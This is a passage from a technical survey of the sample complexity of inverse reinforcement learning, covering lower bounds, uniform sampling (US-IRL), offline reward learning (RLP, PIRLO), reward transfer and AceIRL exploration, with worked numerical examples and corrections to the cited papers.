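This average is for the base problem, in which no coin is bent. That problem is the hardest in the family because any coin could have been the bent one, so the learner has to toss every coin that many times before it can rule them all out.

With time-varying dynamics, the agent waits in the start state for a random time, so it can reach the middle states at about H/2 different steps. The coin for a given state and action may be bent at one of these steps and fair at the others, so each step counts as a separate coin, which makes roughly SAH/2 coins. At least H/2 − 2 steps remain after each toss, so ε′ is at most about 4ε/H, and each coin needs on the order of $H^2\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ tosses. Multiplying the number of coins by the tosses per coin gives a total on the order of $H^3SA\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$.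 With fixed dynamics, the agent doesn't wait and there are only about SA coins, so the total is smaller by a factor of about H.

### Exponentially many possible distributions

The S term comes from problems in which each action can lead to many states. From every middle state, the expert's action $a_0$ now leads to each of $\bar S$ end states with equal probability, where $\bar S$ is about S/2. Any other action leads to end state k with probability $(1+\varepsilon' v_k)/\bar S$. Half the entries of the vector v are +1 and half are −1, so the action is slightly more likely to lead to the end states where $v_k = +1$.

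Vectors that differ in only a few entries give similar feasible sets, so the learner doesn't have to recover v exactly. Metelli and colleagues therefore select a packing of at least $2^{\bar S/5}$ vectors, meaning that any two of them differ in at least a sixteenth of their entries. The feasible sets of any two vectors in the packing are at least $\varepsilon'(H-h_*)/32$ apart. They prove this using a reward that is −1 in the end states that an action makes more likely and +1 in the others, which penalises exactly the bias in v.

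An accurate learner must identify the right vector from the packing. Fano's inequality bounds how well anyone can do this. With M candidates, the average probability of a wrong answer is at least

$$1-\frac{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}+\log 2}{\log M},$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average divergence between the data under each candidate and the data under a common reference, here the unbiased distribution. One query contributes at most $2\varepsilon'^2$, however many end states there are. But log M grows in proportion to S, so the number of queries must too. Each combination of state, action and step takes on the order of $SH^2/\varepsilon^2$ queries, and multiplying by SAH gives $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$.

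The confidence level δ hardly affects this second bound, because even a learner that needs to be right only half the time must learn a number of binary facts proportional to S about every action. Earlier work on reward-free exploration found the same two regimes, one governed by log(1/δ) and the other by S.

### Uniform sampling

A very simple algorithm achieves the same growth rates. Metelli and colleagues call it US-IRL, for uniform-sampling IRL, and it works in rounds:

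1. Query the simulator once for every state, action and step, which takes SAH transitions.
2. Estimate each transition probability by its observed frequency.
3. Compute a confidence width for every state, action and step.
4. If the largest width is at most ε, stop and return the feasible set for the estimated dynamics. Otherwise, run another round.

After n rounds, the width is

$$C_h = 2\sqrt2\,(H-h+1)\sqrt{\frac{\beta(n,\delta)}{n}},\qquad \beta(n,\delta)=\log\frac{SAH}{\delta}+(S-1)\log\left(e\left(1+\frac{n}{S-1}\right)\right).$$

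(The algorithm as printed has 2β under the root, but the proof uses β. The extra factor does no harm to the guarantee but roughly doubles the number of samples.)

The proof derives the width from three facts. By the continuity theorem, the distance between the feasible sets is at most 2(H − h + 1) times the largest total transition error over states, actions and steps. By Pinsker's inequality, this total error is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence between the estimated and true distributions. Jonsson and colleagues (2020) showed that, with high probability, this divergence stays below β/n for every n at once.

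The width depends on how many samples the learner has taken but not on what it observed, so the stopping time can be calculated before the first query. The algorithm also takes as many samples at the last step as at the first, although the last transition can't affect any reward. Sampling each step in proportion to $(H-h+1)^2$ would even out the widths. At H = 20 this would save almost two-thirds of the samples, but the growth rate would stay the same because the sum of the squares up to H is about $H^3/3$, which is why equal sampling can match the lower bound.

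### Where the extra factor of S comes from

Metelli and three co-authors had already analysed uniform sampling for discounted problems in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (2021). They needed on the order of $\gamma^2SA/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ transitions, with only one factor of S, but their target was weaker. They fixed one reference reward in the true set and one in the estimated set, and required only that each have a close match in the other set, as measured by optimal Q-values.

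With a fixed reward, the values V of the next states are fixed numbers. The learner then only has to estimate the expected value of the next state for each state and action, and Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for averages, needs no factor of S. But the Hausdorff distance covers every reward in the set, including those whose values are high exactly where the learner has overestimated a probability and low where it has underestimated one. For those rewards, all the errors in a distribution add up, so the learner has to control the sum of their sizes.

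Metelli and colleagues use the KL result to control this sum because it gives the rate log(1/δ) + S. They write that a "more naïve" use of a 2003 inequality for the total error would give S log(1/δ), which no longer matches when δ is small. A common simplified form of the 2003 inequality does give this product, but a short argument gives log(1/δ) + S without KL. The total error is twice the largest overestimate of the probability of any set of next states. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each of the $2^S$ such sets and adding up the failure probabilities shows that the total error exceeds x with probability at most $2^Se^{-nx^2/2}$. The required n is then proportional to S log 2 + log(1/δ), plus a logarithm for covering all states, actions and steps.

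The KL result holds for all n at once, which matters if a learner looks at its data to decide when to stop. US-IRL doesn't decide this way, so it could fix the number of rounds in advance and use the simpler bound. A matching upper bound requires control of a whole distribution, with S and log(1/δ) added rather than multiplied, and the KL result is one way to get it.

### A worked case with 100 states

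With S = 100, A = 4, H = 20, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and time-varying dynamics, $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ is 320 million. Multiplying this by the bracket in the lower bound, 2.3 + 20 = 22.3, and dividing by 1024 gives 7.0 million transitions. With fixed dynamics, the same calculation gives 0.7 million.

The preprint's upper bound is

$$\frac{8H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{SAH}{\delta}+(S-1)C\right),$$

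where C is a logarithmic factor that equals about 12.3 here. The bracket comes to 1,229 and the bound to $3.1\times10^{12}$.

Neither figure is correct. Solving the stopping rule numerically shows that US-IRL needs 527 million rounds of 8,000 queries each, or $4.2\times10^{12}$ transitions, which exceeds the preprint's upper bound. That bound is too low because the preprint's C is too small. The published version has a larger C, about 32.3, and its bound of $8.2\times10^{12}$ is well above the true stopping time.

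The lower bound has bigger problems. At ε = 0.1, the packing family would need a reward far below −1, which is why the published theorem requires ε ≤ 1/64. The constant on the $S^2$ term is also wrong. The preprint gives 1/5,120, but the numbers in its own proof work out to about 1/2,600,000 for large problems. With that constant and δ = 0.01, the $S^2$ term exceeds the log(1/δ) term only when there are tens of thousands of states.

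The coin family does work at these values. It has 96 middle states, each with 3 actions that could be bent at any of 10 steps, which makes 2,880 coins. Bending a coin changes its probability from 0.5 to 0.525. Detecting that change takes 644 tosses per coin, which gives a lower bound of 1.9 million transitions.

| S = 100, A = 4, H = 20, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 | Single transitions |
|---|---|
| Lower bound, preprint's constants | 7.0 million |
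| Lower bound from the coin family | 1.9 million |
| Upper bound, preprint | 3.1 trillion |
| Upper bound, published version | 8.2 trillion |
| US-IRL, from its stopping rule | 4.2 trillion |
| Uniform sampling with rounds fixed in advance | 0.21 trillion |

The last row uses the simpler argument with $2^S$ sets, which saves a factor of 20 because it has no logarithm multiplying S.

With a simulator that answers a million queries a second, collecting the proven minimum number of samples takes two seconds, and collecting the number US-IRL uses takes seven weeks. The theory doesn't establish where in that range the best algorithm lies. Two differences explain most of the gap. The bent coin changes a distribution by a total of 0.05, while US-IRL must estimate every distribution to within 0.0025, which accounts for a factor of 400. Another factor of about 2,000 comes from US-IRL allowing for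 errors in all 100 probabilities at once, while the coin family involves only two.

The two bounds grow at nearly the same rate. If H doubles to 40, the preprint's lower bound rises by a factor of 8 and US-IRL's stopping time by a factor of 8.7. If S doubles to 200 instead, the factors are 3.8 and 4.0.

An ε of 0.1 is also less strict than it sounds, because it applies to the reward for a single step. Metelli and colleagues bound a planner's loss over a whole episode by 2Hε, which is 4 here, compared with a best possible total reward of 20. Reducing that bound to 0.1 would take about 1,600 times as many samples, even before counting logarithmic factors.

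### Finding one reward instead of all of them

Two earlier results concern a learner that wants a single state-only reward with a margin β, in discounted problems. For Komanduru and Honorio's 2019 guarantee on Ng and Russell's algorithm, Metelli and colleagues report a sample complexity of order

$$\frac{1+\gamma^2\Xi^2}{\alpha\beta^2(1-\gamma)^4}\log\frac1\delta$$

trajectories, up to logarithmic factors. Here Ξ is the number of possible next states, and α is the smallest probability of reaching any given state in one step. If every state can follow every other and α is about 1/S, the bound grows like $S^3$. There is no ε in it because the margin takes over that role. Once the transition estimates are accurate enough compared with β, the recovered reward makes the expert's policy exactly optimal.

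Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added a lower bound of order S log S trajectories for problems with two actions. Their proof also uses Fano's inequality, but it packs rewards instead of transition vectors. In their problems, the expert's action leads to every state with equal probability, so the other action's transition probabilities determine a cone of rewards under which the expert is optimal. Komanduru and Honorio place as many points as possible on a high-dimensional sphere with a minimum angle between them, join neighbouring points into facets, and use each facet to define one cone. The cones don't overlap, so the reward at the centre of each one explains the expert only in its own problem. A learner that returns the correct central reward has therefore identified the problem, and Fano's inequality gives a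 lower bound on the number of trajectories this requires.

The S log S bound and the $S^2$ bound are compatible because they measure different tasks. Komanduru and Honorio count the trajectories a learner needs to pick one reward from a finite list, whereas the 2023 theorem counts the single transitions needed to cover every feasible reward to within ε. The 2023 bounds match each other, but the 2019 and 2021 bounds, $S^3$ and S log S, leave a wide gap for a learner that needs only one reward.

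### When the learner does not know the expert's policy

So far the learner has known what the expert does. In an appendix, Metelli and colleagues drop this assumption but still require $\pi_{\min}$, the known minimum probability of any action that the expert plays at all. US-IRL splits δ equally between the two estimation tasks and adds a term to the width that is 1 until the learner has seen enough expert actions in that state and at that step, and 0 afterwards. (The appendix prints this condition the wrong way round.) The number n of expert actions is enough when

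$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\log(4SAHn^2/\delta)}{\log\big(1/(1-\pi_{\min})\big)}.$$

If $\pi_{\min}$ is 1% in the example with 100 states, the condition requires about 3,100 expert actions for each state and step, or 6.2 million in all. The previous section's lower bound for learning the expert's policy is about 115,000. Both numbers grow at the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

When each query returns both a transition and an expert action, not knowing the expert's policy adds almost nothing to the total number of queries. Learning the dynamics already takes trillions of queries, and these return far more expert actions than the learner needs. They would be enough even if $\pi_{\min}$ were one in a million.

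The comparison changes if the simulator is a computer and the expert is a person. The learner can stop asking the person after 6.2 million answers and continue with the simulator alone, but at ten seconds each, those answers would take the person two years without a break. An expert known to be deterministic would need to give only 2,000 answers, which would take less than six hours.

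## What can be learned from a fixed dataset?

Most demonstrations come as a fixed log, with no simulator to supply what the log leaves out. More data of the same kind won't fill these gaps. If the drivers in a log never turn left at a certain junction, a million more episodes from them won't show where the left turn leads.

In the three-room building, where the expert always moves right, suppose the reward is 1 for being in room 3 at step 3, plus 0.5 for moving left from room 1 at step 1. This reward is feasible, because a robot that starts by moving left can't reach room 3 in time and earns 0.5 instead of 1. But the learner can only work this out if it knows that moving left from room 1 leaves the robot in room 1. If the move led to room 2, starting with it would earn 1.5, and the reward would not be feasible. The expert's episodes contain no left moves, so no number of them would show the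 learner where a left move leads.

Zhao and colleagues aim to estimate the full range of feasible rewards, but they guarantee accuracy only along policies that the data cover. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli instead aim to estimate sets of rewards that the data can determine.

### How well a dataset covers a policy

Let the behaviour policy be the one that produced the data, and the evaluation policy the one for which we want a guarantee. Write $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ for the probability that policy π is in state s at step h and takes action a. Concentrability compares the two policies:

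$$C^\star = \frac{1}{HS}\sum_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\text{eval}}(s,a)}{d_h^{\text{behaviour}}(s,a)},$$

where 0/0 counts as 0. If the evaluation policy does something that the behaviour policy never does, C* is infinite.

Suppose the evaluation policy always moves right, but the data come from a robot that flips a coin at every step. The probability that the robot is in room 1 at step 1 and moves right is 1/2. For room 2 at step 2 it is 1/4, and for room 3 at step 3 it is 1/8. The evaluation policy makes each of these moves with probability 1, so the ratios are 2, 4 and 8. Their sum is 14, and dividing by HS = 9 gives C* ≈ 1.6. With the expert's own episodes, all three ratios are 1 and C* is 1/3.

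Random data quickly become less useful as the task gets longer. In a corridor of 20 rooms with 20 steps, the coin-flipping robot completes the expert's route about once in a million episodes, and C* is about 5,200. Some earlier work on offline reinforcement learning requires a bound on the largest ratio, which is about a million here, so a bound on the average is easier to meet.

### Reward mappings

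Section 2's formula builds every feasible reward from a value function V and a penalty function A for the actions that the expert avoids. Zhao and colleagues treat this formula as a function, the reward mapping, which takes a pair (V, A) and returns a reward. The pair is a hypothesis about the expert: how much each state is worth to them, and how much worse the avoided actions are. (They cap the penalty at H − h + 1, the same slip as in Metelli and colleagues' proof, but this changes only constants in the results.)

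The learner has to estimate the mapping. Zhao and colleagues measure the distance between two rewards by running one policy π under both,

$$d^\pi(r,r') = \max_h\ \mathbb{E}_{s_h\sim\pi}\left|V_h^\pi(s_h;r)-V_h^\pi(s_h;r')\right|,$$

and the distance between two mappings by the worst case over all pairs (V, A) in a chosen collection Θ. States that π never visits don't count, which makes the target reachable without a simulator.

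This comparison is stricter than the Hausdorff distance built on the same $d^\pi$, which allows a reward's closest match to come from a different hypothesis. With an accurate mapping, a user who chooses a particular V and A gets a reward close to the one those choices really imply.

### Reward Learning with Pessimism

Zhao and colleagues' offline algorithm, Reward Learning with Pessimism (RLP), takes K episodes from the behaviour policy. For each step, the data also include either an action by the expert or a yes-or-no label for whether the expert might take the logged action.

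1. Estimate each transition probability by its observed frequency.
2. Record which actions the expert plays in each state at each step.
3. For every state, action, step and hypothesis, compute a penalty b for uncertainty.
4. Put the estimates into the reward formula and subtract b.

If the data contain action a in state s at step h n times (with n set to 1 if there are none), the penalty is

$$b = c\cdot\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{L\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(V_{h+1})}{n}}+\frac{HL}{n}+\frac{\varepsilon}{H}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{L}{n}}\right),\ H\right\}.$$

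Here c is a constant and L is the product of log(HSA/δ) and log N, where log N measures how rich the collection Θ is. The first term comes from Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the error of an average using its variance. If all the likely next states have about the same value, the variance is small and a few samples are enough. The second term covers small samples. The third accounts for checking a finite grid of value functions instead of all of them.

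In the two-room building with the sticking door, let V at step 2 be 1 in room 2 and 0 in room 1. Suppose the log contains 100 attempts to move right from room 1 at step 1, and the door opened in 85 of them instead of the expected 90. The formula subtracts the estimated value of the next state, which is 0.85 instead of 0.90, so the estimated reward is 0.05 too high. With δ = 0.05 and both c and log N set to 1, the first two terms of the penalty are 0.08 and 0.10. Subtracting the penalty makes the estimate at least 0.13 too low.

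When an action is missing from the log, its penalty reaches the cap of cH and its estimated reward becomes very low. Failing to notice one of the expert's actions also lowers the estimate, because the formula then subtracts an A-term that the true reward doesn't have.

### Why the estimate has to be too low

The first section used the robot to show how a planner can chase points that don't exist. The proof that low estimates prevent this is short. Let π be a policy that the data cover and that is within $\bar\varepsilon$ of optimal for the true reward r. Let $\hat\pi$ be the planner's policy, which is within ε′ of optimal for the estimate $\hat r$. Writing V for the total reward from the start state,

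$$V^{\hat\pi}(r)\ \ge\ V^{\hat\pi}(\hat r)\ \ge\ V^{\pi}(\hat r)-\varepsilon'\ \ge\ V^{\pi}(r)-\varepsilon-\varepsilon'\ \ge\ V^{\star}(r)-\bar\varepsilon-\varepsilon-\varepsilon'.$$

The first inequality holds because $\hat r$ never exceeds r, a property that Zhao and colleagues call monotonicity. The second holds because the planner did nearly as well as it could on $\hat r$, the third because the two rewards are close along π, and the last because π is nearly optimal. Only the first step involves the true reward of the planner's own policy, which could go anywhere, including places with no data. Accuracy along π can't help there, so the estimate has to be low everywhere. (Zhao and colleagues' Proposition 3.3 has $2\bar\varepsilon$ in place of $\bar\varepsilon$, so this argument is slightly tighter.)

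If the data come from the expert, we can take π to be the expert's policy, which is optimal under every feasible reward. The planner then performs nearly as well as the expert in the same environment. But behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions, is meant to achieve the same result without a reward, so learning a reward is useful mainly when the environment changes.

### How many episodes RLP needs

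For small ε, RLP needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^4SC^\star\log N}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, ignoring logarithms. For all pairs (V, A), log N is about S, so the bound becomes $H^4S^2C^\star/\varepsilon^2$. If the user has only a short list of hypotheses, log N is at most the logarithm of the list's length. When the expert supplies actions instead of yes-or-no answers, there is another term, $H^2SC^\star/(\pi_{\min}\varepsilon)$, where $\pi_{\min}$ is again the smallest probability with which the expert plays any action they play at all.

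If the evaluation policy is the expert's and the rewards lie between −1 and 1, $H^4$ falls to $H^3$. An episode's total reward has a variance of at most about $H^2$, and the uncertainty at the individual steps must add up to no more than that, whereas the general analysis allows $H^2$ at each of the H steps. The condition on $\pi_{\min}$ also disappears, which matters for human demonstrators because their rare slips made it hard to defend. An action that the expert almost never takes has almost no effect on the expert's average reward, so missing it adds little error.

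When the data are the expert's own episodes, Zhao and colleagues set C* to 1, which gives $H^3S\log N/\varepsilon^2$. Under their definition, that value is correct if the expert is deterministic, but C* can be as large as A if the expert randomises among all the actions.

They prove that any algorithm that recovers the whole mapping with probability at least 2/3 needs at least on the order of $H^2SC^\star\min\{S,A\}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The proof reuses the packing of transition vectors from the previous section. The learner needs about $H^2S/\varepsilon^2$ observations of one particular state-action pair, and that pair appears in the dataset only about once every $C^\star\min\{S,A\}$ episodes.

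Zhao and colleagues describe the bounds as nearly tight, which is fair when there are at least as many actions as states, since the bounds then differ by a factor of $H^2$. Most tabular problems have far more states than actions, which widens the gap by another factor of S/A. With S = 100, A = 4, H = 20, C* = 1 and ε = 1, the general upper bound is 1.6 billion episodes and the lower bound is 160,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. Zhao and colleagues attribute the min{S, A} factor in the lower bound to technicalities in their construction and leave open whether it could be S.

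They also conclude that IRL is "no harder than standard RL" in this setting. For comparison, *Offline Inverse RL* cites a 2021 algorithm that finds a good policy for a known reward from about $H^3SC^\star/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, with a matching lower bound. RLP needs close to this number of episodes for a few hypotheses, but about S times as many for all of them at once, which is a hundred times as many in the example.

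### Sets of rewards that the data can determine

Lazzati and colleagues object that partial data, however plentiful, can't recover Zhao and colleagues' target exactly. A reward in that target has to make the expert optimal in every state, including states where the expert was never observed. They prove that if the data miss at least one state at every step, the only rewards certain to meet this requirement are almost constant. From step 2 onwards, the expert's actions must all earn the same amount at a given step, whatever the state, and the other actions can't earn more. Even the simple reward for reaching the charger isn't certain to qualify, because the learner doesn't know what the expert would do in an unvisited room or where the moves from it lead.

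They therefore return to the textbook definition, in which a reward is feasible if no policy collects more from the start than the expert. The learner no longer needs to know the expert's actions in unvisited states, but it still needs to know where untried actions lead. Let $\mathcal{P}$ contain every transition model that agrees with the true one wherever the behaviour policy can go, and let $\mathcal{R}_{p'}$ be the feasible set under model p′. They define

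$$\mathcal{R}^{\cap}=\bigcap_{p'\in\mathcal{P}}\mathcal{R}_{p'},\qquad \mathcal{R}^{\cup}=\bigcup_{p'\in\mathcal{P}}\mathcal{R}_{p'}.$$

The subset $\mathcal{R}^\cap$ contains the rewards that are feasible whatever the missing transitions are, and the superset $\mathcal{R}^\cup$ contains every reward that is feasible under some possible values of those transitions. The true feasible set lies between the two, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that no tighter pair can be learned from the same data.

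If the dataset contains only the expert's episodes in the three-room building, the charger reward belongs to the subset, because no route can earn more than 1. A reward that gives 1 for moving left at step 1 and 0 otherwise is outside the superset, because the expert earns 0 and could have earned 1. The reward with the 0.5 bonus for moving left from room 1 is in the superset but not the subset, so the data can't determine whether the expert is optimal under it.

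Both of their algorithms use one dataset from the expert and another from a behaviour policy that sometimes plays the expert's actions. The simpler one, IRLO, estimates the transitions and puts them into the definitions of the reward sets. These sets are infinite, so IRLO tests whether a given reward belongs to them by computing the highest and lowest Q-values that the missing transitions allow. Each test takes on the order of $HS^2A$ steps.

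IRLO can certify a reward wrongly if its transition estimates are slightly off. PIRLO, the pessimistic version, considers every transition model within a margin of error of the estimate, and certifies a reward only if the expert's action has a lowest value across these models at least as high as the highest value of any alternative. With probability at least 1 − δ, even with little data, the estimated subset contains only feasible rewards and the estimated superset contains every feasible reward. The two values compared may come from different models, which makes PIRLO more conservative than necessary but avoids an optimisation problem that is hard in general. A test takes only a factor of log S longer than in IRLO.

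IRLO needs, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{H^3Z\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac1\delta+S_{\max}\right)$$

behaviour episodes, plus enough to see every reachable combination at least once. Z is the number of combinations of state, action and step that the behaviour policy can reach, at most SAH, and $S_{\max}$ is the largest number of states it can reach at any one step. The number of expert episodes doesn't depend on ε, because they only have to reveal where the expert goes and what they do there. PIRLO adds a term in which $H^6/\rho$ replaces $H^3Z$, where ρ is the smallest probability with which the behaviour policy visits any combination that the expert uses. For the coin-flipping robot, ρ is 1/8 in the three-room building and about one in a million in the 20-room corridor. Nobody has proved a lower bound for these targets, so the $H^6$ may come from the analysis and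 not from the problem. The ε here isn't comparable with RLP's either. It measures differences between rewards, added up over the steps and scaled by the largest reward.

Lazzati and colleagues also prove that, with data from the expert alone, a certified reward can never give an avoided action more immediate reward than the expert's action in the same state. The learner can't rule out that both actions lead to the same place, in which case the higher immediate reward would make the avoided action the better choice. No certified reward can therefore express a sacrifice now for a gain later, which is a large part of a reward's purpose. Trying other actions removes this limit. Once the robot has learned that a left move from room 1 leaves it in room 1, it can certify a reward that gives 0.5 for that move at step 1 and 1 for being in room 2 at step 2.

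### What a user can do with the results

RLP suits someone who wants a reward to plan with. The user supplies V and A and gets a reward that is safe to optimise, though the penalties may make it infeasible. PIRLO suits someone who already has a reward, perhaps from another IRL algorithm, and wants to check it. The result is yes, no or undecided, and the expert is exactly optimal under a certified reward. A "no" is more informative than a "yes", since the zero reward always passes. Lazzati and colleagues tried PIRLO on highway driving data, with rewards that people can interpret.

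Neither method picks a reward for the user. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, make that step easier. They point out that RLP's penalties are not linear in V, so the average of two rewards from its estimated set may fall outside the set, which makes the set hard to search. Their own set is defined by linear inequalities, so a standard solver can find the reward in it that most favours the expert over, say, a policy that acts at random. This choice avoids the zero reward. Human comparisons between episodes can be added as further inequalities. Under a coverage assumption, every reward in the set makes the expert optimal to within an error that shrinks like $\sqrt{SA/N}$, where N is now the number of expert trajectories. But the method gives zero reward to actions missing from the data, whereas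 RLP gives them a very low one. If the rewards for recorded actions are negative, a planner could choose the missing actions instead.

All these guarantees apply to small, tabular environments. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proposes an offline feasible-set method for larger environments and tests it on a grid world and on fine-tuning a language model.

### Taking the reward to another environment

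Suppose the learner collects data in a source environment with transitions p and wants to use the reward in a target environment with the same states and actions but transitions p′. Zhao and colleagues call a target policy π′ weakly transferable from the behaviour policy π if

$$\frac{d_h^{p',\pi'}(s,a)}{d_h^{p,\pi}(s,a)}\le C^{\text{w}}\quad\text{for all } h,s,a.$$

Whatever π′ does in the target, the data from the source must contain it reasonably often.

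Suppose the target is the three-room building with a door between rooms 2 and 3 that sticks half the time. A robot that always moves right is now in room 2 at step 3 in half of its episodes. The expert was never in room 2 at step 3 in the source, so $C^{\text{w}}$ is infinite with the expert's episodes, even though they gave the best coverage in the original building. With the coin-flipping robot's data, $C^{\text{w}}$ is 4.

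When the condition holds, RLP needs on the order of $H^4SAC^{\text{w}}\log N/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. A planner in the target environment then gets the same guarantee as before if some near-optimal policy there is weakly transferable. The extra factor of A comes from a step in the proof that counts every action in every state, and it disappears when the target policy is deterministic.

If the learner can explore the source, it can choose the behaviour policy that best fits the target. Zhao and colleagues call the resulting constant $C^{\text{tran}}$. In the sticking-door example it is 1.5, which the learner achieves by moving left at step 1 in a third of the episodes and right in the rest. The number of episodes their online algorithm needs has leading term $HSAC^{\text{tran}}(C^{\text{tran}}+H^3\log N)/\varepsilon^2$.

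These conditions control the error in estimating the reward for a given V and A, but they don't help the user choose the right V. Because V acts as a shaping potential, it can change the best behaviour in the target, as with the boarded-up door in the first section. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that for a wide class of models of the expert, this ambiguity rules out any guarantee that the learned reward has the right optimal policies under new transitions. Demonstrations from different environments can remove the ambiguity, but more data from the same environment can't. For experts who get a bonus for randomness, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two experts with the same reward and sufficiently different transitions are enough for the learned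 reward to transfer to any transitions. It also proves that under suitable conditions, one expert is enough for transfer to slightly different transitions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes a version of its method for experts with little time that chooses all the environments before the first demonstration.

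## What does it cost when the learner must explore?

In the online setting, a robot can learn what happens at the end of a corridor only by getting there, and every attempt takes time. The expert shows the robot what to do in each state it visits.

Lindner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent standing where four paths meet, each leading to a different object. An expert recommends a path, but the agent doesn't know how hard the paths are to walk or what the objects are worth to the expert. The expert may prefer a treasure to a carrot and still recommend another path because the treasure is hard to reach. The agent has to walk the paths to learn how passable each one is before it can tell which rewards are consistent with the advice.

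Walking at random is a poor way to explore. In the test environment Double Chain, 31 states lie in a row, the agent starts in the middle, and an episode lasts 20 steps. An agent that picks left or right by coin flip reaches the right-hand end about once in 2,500 episodes, so it will collect many samples from the middle of the chain long before it collects any from the end.

### How AceIRL chooses where to go

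Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, AceIRL (Active exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning), keeps a confidence width for the reward of every state, action and step. With rewards between 0 and 1, and n visits so far to that combination, the width is

$$C_h(s,a)=(H-h+1)\,\min\left\{1,\;2\sqrt{\frac{2\ell}{n}}\right\},\qquad \ell=\log\frac{24SAHn^2}{\delta}.$$

A large width matters only if a policy might go there. AceIRL therefore adds up the widths along the agent's possible routes, using the estimated transitions $\hat p$:

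$$E_h(s,a)=\min\Big\{H-h+1,\;\;C_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}E_{h+1}(s',a')\Big\}.$$

Apart from the cap, this is the Bellman equation with the width in place of the reward, so any ordinary planner can find the policy with the most total uncertainty along its path. AceIRL Greedy, a simple version of the algorithm, follows that policy until $4\max_a E_1(s_1,a)\le\varepsilon$, where $s_1$ is the start state. The factor of 4 arises because the guarantee compares two policies, the best one under the true reward and the one a planner finds from the estimates, and the learner may have misjudged both the transitions and the reward for each.

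Greedy exploration wastes effort in two ways. If the agent runs a batch of episodes before updating its estimates, it keeps returning to a place that was uncertain at the start of the batch but no longer is. It also explores routes that no good policy would take. The full AceIRL corrects both, and each round has four steps:

1. Predict the widths after the next batch of $N_E$ episodes, by adding to each n the number of visits that a candidate exploration policy would make.
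2. Choose the exploration policy that makes the largest total predicted width along any plausibly optimal policy as small as possible.
3. Run that policy for $N_E$ episodes, recording transitions and expert actions.
4. Update the estimates and stop if the rule above holds, with E now computed over plausibly optimal policies only.

To decide which policies are plausibly optimal, AceIRL uses any standard IRL algorithm to find one reward that fits the data, then keeps the policies that score within $10\varepsilon_k$ of the best policy under that reward. $\varepsilon_k$ is the largest total width along any policy that was still plausible in the previous round. $\varepsilon_k$ starts at $H/10$, so every policy qualifies at first.

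Step 2 is a convex problem, even though it compares every exploration policy with every plausible one. A policy can be written as a list of visit probabilities, which obey linear constraints. For fixed widths, finding the plausible policy with the largest total width is then a linear programme, and its dual turns the maximum into a minimum. The predicted widths shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, which is a convex function of the visits. A standard solver can therefore find the exploration policy, but it must do so again in every round.

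### What the bounds guarantee

According to Lindner and colleagues, AceIRL needs on the order of $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ transitions in the worst case. In their proof, they count $H^4SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes of $H$ transitions each. They get the same rate for uniform sampling with a simulator, and conclude that a learner doesn't need a simulator.

Both rates are missing a factor of S, because the proof treats the value function V as fixed. As in the simulator setting, covering every feasible reward at once requires that extra factor. Zhao and colleagues noticed the gap and put AceIRL's requirement at $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, plus $H^2SA/(\pi_{\min}\varepsilon)$ for learning which actions a randomising expert plays. The simulator analysis also treats V as fixed, so exploring still needs no more data than the simulator at this level of precision.

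Lindner and colleagues also state a bound that depends on the problem:

$$\frac{H^4SA}{\Delta^2}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon_{\tau-1}^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ transitions},$$

where τ is the last round and Δ is the smallest advantage, in absolute value, of any action under the feasible reward closest to the estimate. The idea is sensible. If every wrong action is clearly worse than the right one, the learner can discard bad policies early and stop exploring for their sake. With small batches, $\varepsilon_{\tau-1}$ should end up close to ε, and the bound would then hardly depend on ε at all.

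As printed, though, the minimum is over all actions, including the optimal ones, whose advantage is zero, so Δ is always zero and the bound is infinite. Leaving the optimal actions out of the minimum doesn't repair the proof, which still requires every action's width to be smaller than a multiple of its advantage. For an optimal action, that means a width of zero, which would take infinite data. A saving of this kind may well exist, but the published argument doesn't establish it.

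### AceIRL in small environments

Lindner and colleagues tested AceIRL in five simulated environments with a deterministic expert. Four Paths has 41 states, 4 actions and 20 steps. Each path is ten states long and has its own failure probability, drawn between 0 and 0.3. A failed move takes the agent backwards, and the end of one path gives a reward of 1. Double Chain gives its reward at one end, and moves go the wrong way 10% of the time. The other three are much smaller: a six-state chain, a 3 × 3 grid, and random environments with nine states.

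The score measures how far the learned policy falls short of the best policy, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. The table shows how many transitions each method needed to bring the score below 0.4, averaged over 50 runs. Each batch contained 50 episodes in the first two environments and one episode in the rest. TRAVEL is an adaptive simulator method that Metelli and three co-authors published in 2021.

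| Method | Four Paths | Double Chain | Chain | Grid | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, uniform sampling | 1,900 | 1,980 | 78 | 43 | 22 |
| Simulator, TRAVEL | 1,560 | 1,120 | 76 | 35 | 27 |
| Random exploration | 17,840 | 23,640 | 161 | 45 | 22 |
| AceIRL Greedy | 24,180 | 16,240 | 153 | 46 | 23 |
| AceIRL | 10,780 | 11,580 | 142 | 48 | 21 |

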